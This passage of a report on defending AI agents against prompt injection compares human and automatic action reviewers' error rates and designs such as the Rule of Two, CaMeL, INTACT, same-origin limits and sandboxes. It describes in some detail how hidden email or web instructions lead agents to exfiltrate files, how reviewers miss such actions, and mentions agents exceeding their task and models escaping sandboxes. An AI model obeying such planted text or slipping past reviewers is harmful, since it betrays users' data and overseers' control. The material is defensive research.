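When supervising, participants also concentrated on whatever Operator had selected and overlooked the rest of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Eight people described switching between Operator's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Several also disliked it choosing between reasonable products without asking them. Participants watched a recording, which may have been easier than supervising a live agent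 while doing other work, so these problems could be worse in practice.

### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

The results for automatic reviewers vary even more than those for people. The table gives their published error rates. Anthropic's figures come from its March and August articles. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's reviewer independently.

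| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions by employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Artificial attempts at data theft | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | Deliberately ambiguous tasks, actions the reviewer assessed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Commands from the study with testers | 11% | – |
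| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% | – |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | – |

The 17% in Anthropic's March article comes from only 52 real actions that went further than the user had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 7% was 12% before Anthropic improved the reviewer in response to Apollo's attacks. For OpenAI's reviewer, the miss rate for prompt injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% if the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say many of the extra misses weren't serious.

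Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits weren't. Anthropic's reviewer blocked about 30% of the harmful actions it assessed and 32% of the harmless ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. Of all the harmful actions in the test, 81.0% went ahead. The tasks were designed to be unusually hard, and no people attempted them, so a careful user might not have done much better, though they would at least have known what they wanted.

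Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic's March article describes the 17% as arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been checking every action carefully, but calls the reviewer a substantial improvement for someone who had switched prompts off.

### How many decisions, when and how large?

An automatic reviewer can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions, so only three reached a person.

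Fewer prompts aren't enough on their own, though. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that asking less often helped only if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. The simulation assumed how fatigue works, but Yan's experiment supports the same conclusion. In one version, an automatic reviewer handled routine actions and sent only ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the 59.6% among those who were asked about all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

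In another version of the experiment, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but people blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who were asked to approve every action. Most of what got through was activity they had approved when asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but the experiment didn't test this.

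The outcome also depends on who has the final say on a suspicious action. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. It would flag about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person decided on all 49, nearly one request in five would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, so close attention would be much more worthwhile. But if that person approved 46% of the dangerous ones, as people did in Yan's second version, only about five would be stopped. If the reviewer's refusals were final, about nine would be stopped, but the agent would have to complete the 40 harmless actions another way or abandon them. Claude Code normally treats refusals as final until there have been three in a row or 20 in a session, then turns to the user.

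How much a person can catch depends on when the agent asks. If a user approves a plan before the agent reads a hostile error report, the plan can't include the action that the report will lead to. So approving plans protects against this kind of attack only if the agent has to ask again when it departs from the plan. A check after the task is too late to stop a payment or a password leak. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

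People don't stay alert for long after seeing an agent fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 50% of hidden faults when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught one of 11. The sample is very small, but it suggests that occasional fake attacks, like the simulated phishing emails that employers send, might improve attention only briefly.

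An approval request probably works best when it covers more than a single command but less than a whole plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, which tells the user very little. A plan tells them more but may leave out the detail that makes a step dangerous. If a request covered one consequence, such as sending a named file to a named company, the user could compare it with what they had asked for. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject a whole approach, since a user who rejects only one command may soon face a similar request.

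## Which designs put a barrier back?

Some designs can stop an attack even after it has misled the model, because they limit what the agent can reach or do next. These limits usually also prevent some useful work, as the narrowest interface in the Vela test did. Before deciding where to put a limit, a designer has to find the decisions that disappeared when the agent took over.

### Finding the missing decisions in a mail assistant

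For an assistant that reads a user's mail, searches the user's files and sends messages without asking, a reviewer can list, in order, the decisions the user made when doing this work by hand. Next to each decision, the reviewer notes what makes it now, or that nothing does. The same steps can be used for other agents.

| Decision the user used to make | What decides now | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Should I open this message? | Nothing: the assistant reads whatever the spam filter delivers | X |
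| 2. Is the sender genuine? | The model | |
| 3. Does the message call for any action? | The model | |
| 4. Should this sender's request reach my files? | Nothing: the search tool checks only the user's own access | X |
| 5. What should the reply contain? | The model | |
| 6. May this recipient see it? | Nothing: the mail service accepts any address | X |
| 7. Should I send it now? | Nothing: the assistant sends the message once it is written | X |

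A cautious model may still object at a marked point, but the system doesn't require it to consider whether it should. At unmarked points, protection depends entirely on the model's resistance to deception.

An attacker who wants a file sent by email has to get past nearly all of these points. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so a single barrier that never fails would stop the attack. A designer can therefore put that barrier where it burdens the user least, provided the list includes every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that loaded automatically, so a barrier at points 6 and 7 would not have stopped the leak.

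### Trust zones and a same-origin rule

Trail of Bits analysed browser agents in a similar way, but looked at where data moves instead of who decides. Trail of Bits divides the system into four trust zones:

- the agent's own conversation and working memory
- the servers of outside companies, mainly the one that runs the model
- each website the user deals with
- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages

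Tools move data between these zones, and some movements are dangerous. An outsider's text can enter the conversation, and so can private data from a website. Data from the conversation can change something on a website, such as which account is logged in, or be sent to the open internet. An attacker who can only get text in can make the agent give false answers. If data can also be sent out, the attacker can steal the conversation and any private data the agent can fetch.

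Trail of Bits proposes to extend the browser's same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins (roughly, websites) whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once it has read one site, it may send requests only to that site. After it has read two or more, it may not send any, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's output. Each file counts as a separate origin. A web search returns text from many sites, so the agent could search only before it had read anything else.

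This rule would stop the attack in which a malicious page made an agent fetch private data from another site, but not every attack that stays within one site. In the Instagram attack, for example, the agent could send the stolen data through Instagram's own chat. The mail assistant has the same weakness if the whole mailbox counts as one origin, since it reads and sends through the same service.

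The Trail of Bits rule would severely limit anyone who wants an agent to work across several sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Trail of Bits has not measured how many tasks the rule would block or how many attacks it would stop, and says more research is needed.

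Google chose a looser limit for Chrome. For each task, a gatekeeper that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides which sites (web origins) are relevant. The agent may read all of these sites, but may click and type on only some of them. This lets it shop across two sites, but the protection depends on the gatekeeper choosing correctly. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. A separate model also compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action instead of the web page, so the page's content can't reach it directly.

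A simpler option is to run the agent in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure but acknowledges that it removes much of the convenience people want from an agentic browser.

### Limiting which powers an agent holds at once

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a rule of thumb that needs no new software. It is to avoid combining three powers in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. Users can create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different makers, and no single vendor can then fix it. One tool may also supply all three. Willison describes a GitHub connection that could read bug reports from strangers, access private projects,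 and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates externally

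Property C is broader than Willison's third power because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase. An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Its properties can also change during a session. For instance, the agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

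Meta gives no measurements of how many attacks the rule stops or how much work it prevents. It acknowledges that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as an agent that runs in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. The exception for supervised agents is also a weak point, because testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way a design that follows the rule can fail. The rule also doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as a planted email that makes the assistant give its user a false summary.

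### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants. A planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to fetch the records, summarise them and send the summary to Julie. Ordinary software then runs the program. The planning model never receives the records, because a second model, which has no tools, reads them and writes the summary.

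An instruction hidden in an applicant's record might spoil the summary, but it can't make the program email a stranger, because the program has no step that does so. At most, untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The software also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a company can add policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

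In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems where a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no added policies.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
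| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Every remaining attack that succeeded did so because the attacker's text turned from data into an instruction as it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also demonstrated this with the request about job applicants. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the attacker's text, into its request to the agent that sends messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added an email to an outside address. Both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

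CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. The main difficulty is that the planning model must write its program before seeing any results, so it can't adjust when a tool returns something unexpected. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. Passing data separately between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points.

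### Checking what a page element can do

CaMeL is hard to apply to web browsing, because an agent can't plan its clicks without seeing the page, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the untrusted regions before the page reaches the agent. A person or a model first has to label those regions correctly. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that one wrong label raised the success rate of attacks against this method from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on instructions to the model.

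Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records which party's script created or changed each element of a page and what that element can do in a browser, such as open another page if it's a link. The model then looks at one element at a time and decides whether the task needs it. INTACT doesn't try to recognise malicious text, but instructions in a paragraph can influence only the model's decision about that paragraph, which has nothing to click. INTACT prompts the user before acting on any element that comes from a third party, such as an advertiser.

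It is hard to tell who wrote an element on a web page. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, browsers misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way. A limit based only on origins would therefore give much third-party content the same trust as the site's own.

To test INTACT, Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them, so that the result wouldn't depend on the model's caution. A conventional agent that read the whole page at once followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and each of those produced at most a request for the user's consent. Most of these were clicks on the attacker's "Continue" button. Half of the attacks tried to make the agent copy information from the page into the attacker's form, and INTACT never copied it. Even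 a user who approved every request would therefore have given away little.

INTACT should also cause less approval fatigue than a prompt for every action, since about 90% of the ordinary tasks needed no consent.

Iqbal puts the loss of usefulness at 3.7% of tasks, where a judging model rated only the conventional agent's plan adequate. The real loss may be larger. The judging model's ratings were inconclusive for about a third of the plans, nobody carried the plans out, and 10% of INTACT's plans were rated clearly inadequate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional agent's. INTACT also can't compare elements with each other, as it would need to do to find the cheapest flight. Its planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5 and cost about twice as much, though still less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5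 seconds.

INTACT assumes that the website itself is honest, so it would not have stopped Comet from paying the fake Walmart shop.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Sandboxes and narrow credentials reduce the damage an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. Rashidi summarises several designs. IsolateGPT keeps an agent's add-ons apart and lets them communicate only through channels with set permissions, which added less than 30% overhead for most of the requests tested. The Open Agent Passport checks each action against a policy before it runs. With a strict policy, it lowered attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, assuming they couldn't tamper with the checking software. A strict policy can also block legitimate work, so the 0% alone doesn't show that the policy is worth using.

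Permissions can also expire. PORTICO gives an agent access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is done. This helps when the user's last real decision was to connect an account months earlier. Other sandboxes can undo some of an agent's changes, such as deleting a file, but can't recall an email it has already sent.

However, an agent may escape its sandbox. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately planted in the software meant to contain them. Users may also never turn the sandbox on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that the sandbox is optional in OpenClaw and is described in its documentation as "not a perfect security boundary". In the AgentCore attack, the agent's virtual machine held credentials that worked from anywhere. Sophos describes one tool that addresses this by keeping credentials out of the agent's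 memory.

A sandbox would achieve little for the mail assistant, because an attacker wants it to find files and send messages, which is already its job. Narrower credentials would help more. The user could let it search only one folder, or write drafts but not send them.

### Two designs applied to the mail assistant

Meta uses a similar mail assistant to explain its rule and suggests three ways to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The third option is probably the most useful, since people want help with mail from strangers and with their own files. The table compares that option with CaMeL at the four marked points.

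| Marked point | Rule of Two, with restricted sending | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening the message | Still open | The planning model never reads it, but the model without tools does |
| 4. Letting the sender's request reach files | Still open | Closed: the assistant searches only if the user's request calls for it |
| 6. Choosing who may see the contents | Closed for strangers, if the user checks drafts properly | Closed if the user named the recipient, otherwise needs a policy |
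| 7. Sending | Closed for strangers, with the same condition | Closed unless the user's request calls for a message |

Suppose an email tells the assistant to collect private files and send them to an outsider. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant may gather the files, but it can't send the message to the outsider until the user has reviewed it. If the user had asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, CaMeL would stop the attack earlier, because its plan would include no step for searching files or sending a message.

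CaMeL protects less when the request is open-ended. If a user says "answer whatever needs answering", the plan has to include sending messages to people the assistant will learn about only from the mail. Because their addresses come from untrusted text, the company needs a policy on who may receive what. Writing that policy well is much like drawing up the Rule of Two's list of trusted recipients. The two designs can work together, with CaMeL closing point 4 and the list closing point 6.

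### Official advice on eliminating prompt injection

Government agencies advise containing prompt injection, but they differ in how firmly they rule out a complete fix. The most pessimistic statement comes from David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection completely.

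SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whereas Hardy's compiler could be repaired.

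The NCSC article recommends limits that don't depend on a model. It also quotes a principle from an online discussion that when a model processes a party's content, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its user would give the stranger. This is stricter than the Rule of Two with restricted sending, because it would also close point 4. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

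The US standards agency NIST is less absolute. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) predicts that hijacked agents will remain "a persistent challenge". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, updated in December 2025, notes that some defences are available and focuses on how to test them.

The strictest practical advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies, including the NCSC and the US agencies CISA and the NSA. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant with access to a whole mailbox is unlikely to qualify. The agencies recommend filters for prompt injection but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" the common risks. David C is warier of filters that look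 for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

### Will better models make these limits unnecessary?

Some people in the industry expect training to solve prompt injection. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog comment on Meta's article, says that some at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed it could be fixed. OpenAI was more cautious in a December 2025 public statement, quoted by Iqbal, which called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

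Relying on training can still make sense with an imperfect model, as long as attacks succeed so rarely that the remaining harm is smaller than the value of the useful work the limits prevent. Meta's rule is compatible with this, since it applies only until models can reliably refuse prompt injection.

The best evidence comes from tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1, but none of 949 worked on the newer GPT-5.5. CaMeL could not lower that rate any further, and on AssetOpsBench it reduced the two strongest models' task success by an average of 13.4 points. Trajectory Labs also found very low attack success rates for Anthropic's latest models.

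Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading their result of zero as immunity, because attacks designed for a particular model have worked on every leading model in large-scale tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the success rate from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. That model is now very old, and newer ones may be harder to adapt attacks to, as Claude Sonnet 5's resistance to tailored phishing emails suggests.

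Even if GPT-5.5's result of no successful attacks in 949 attempts is accurate, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, which still matters if an attacker can try many times. Willison similarly argues that stopping 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security.

Better models also lose less performance under these limits. CaMeL lowers the scores of the two strongest models by 13.4 points, compared with about 27 points for the other three. That loss may be acceptable for an assistant that could send a company's files to a stranger, but probably not for one that can only read public web pages.
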